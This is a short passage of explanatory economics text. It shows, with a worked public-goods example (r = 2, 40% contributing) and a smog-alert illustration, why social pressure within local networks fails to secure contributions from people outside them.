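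A global good also needs these ties to reach most of the people whose contributions matter. With r = 2, contributors profit only if more than half the group contributes. If local pressure led 40% of the population to contribute their full 20 units and nobody else gave anything, everyone would receive 16 units, including the 60% who gave nothing. Each contributor would lose 4 units, so the contributors would be better off if they all stopped.

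The people outside the network may also matter most. Residents of a smoggy town can punish the family next door for driving during an alert by refusing them favours, but this doesn't work on commuters from the next town, because the two groups don't rely on each other for favours.
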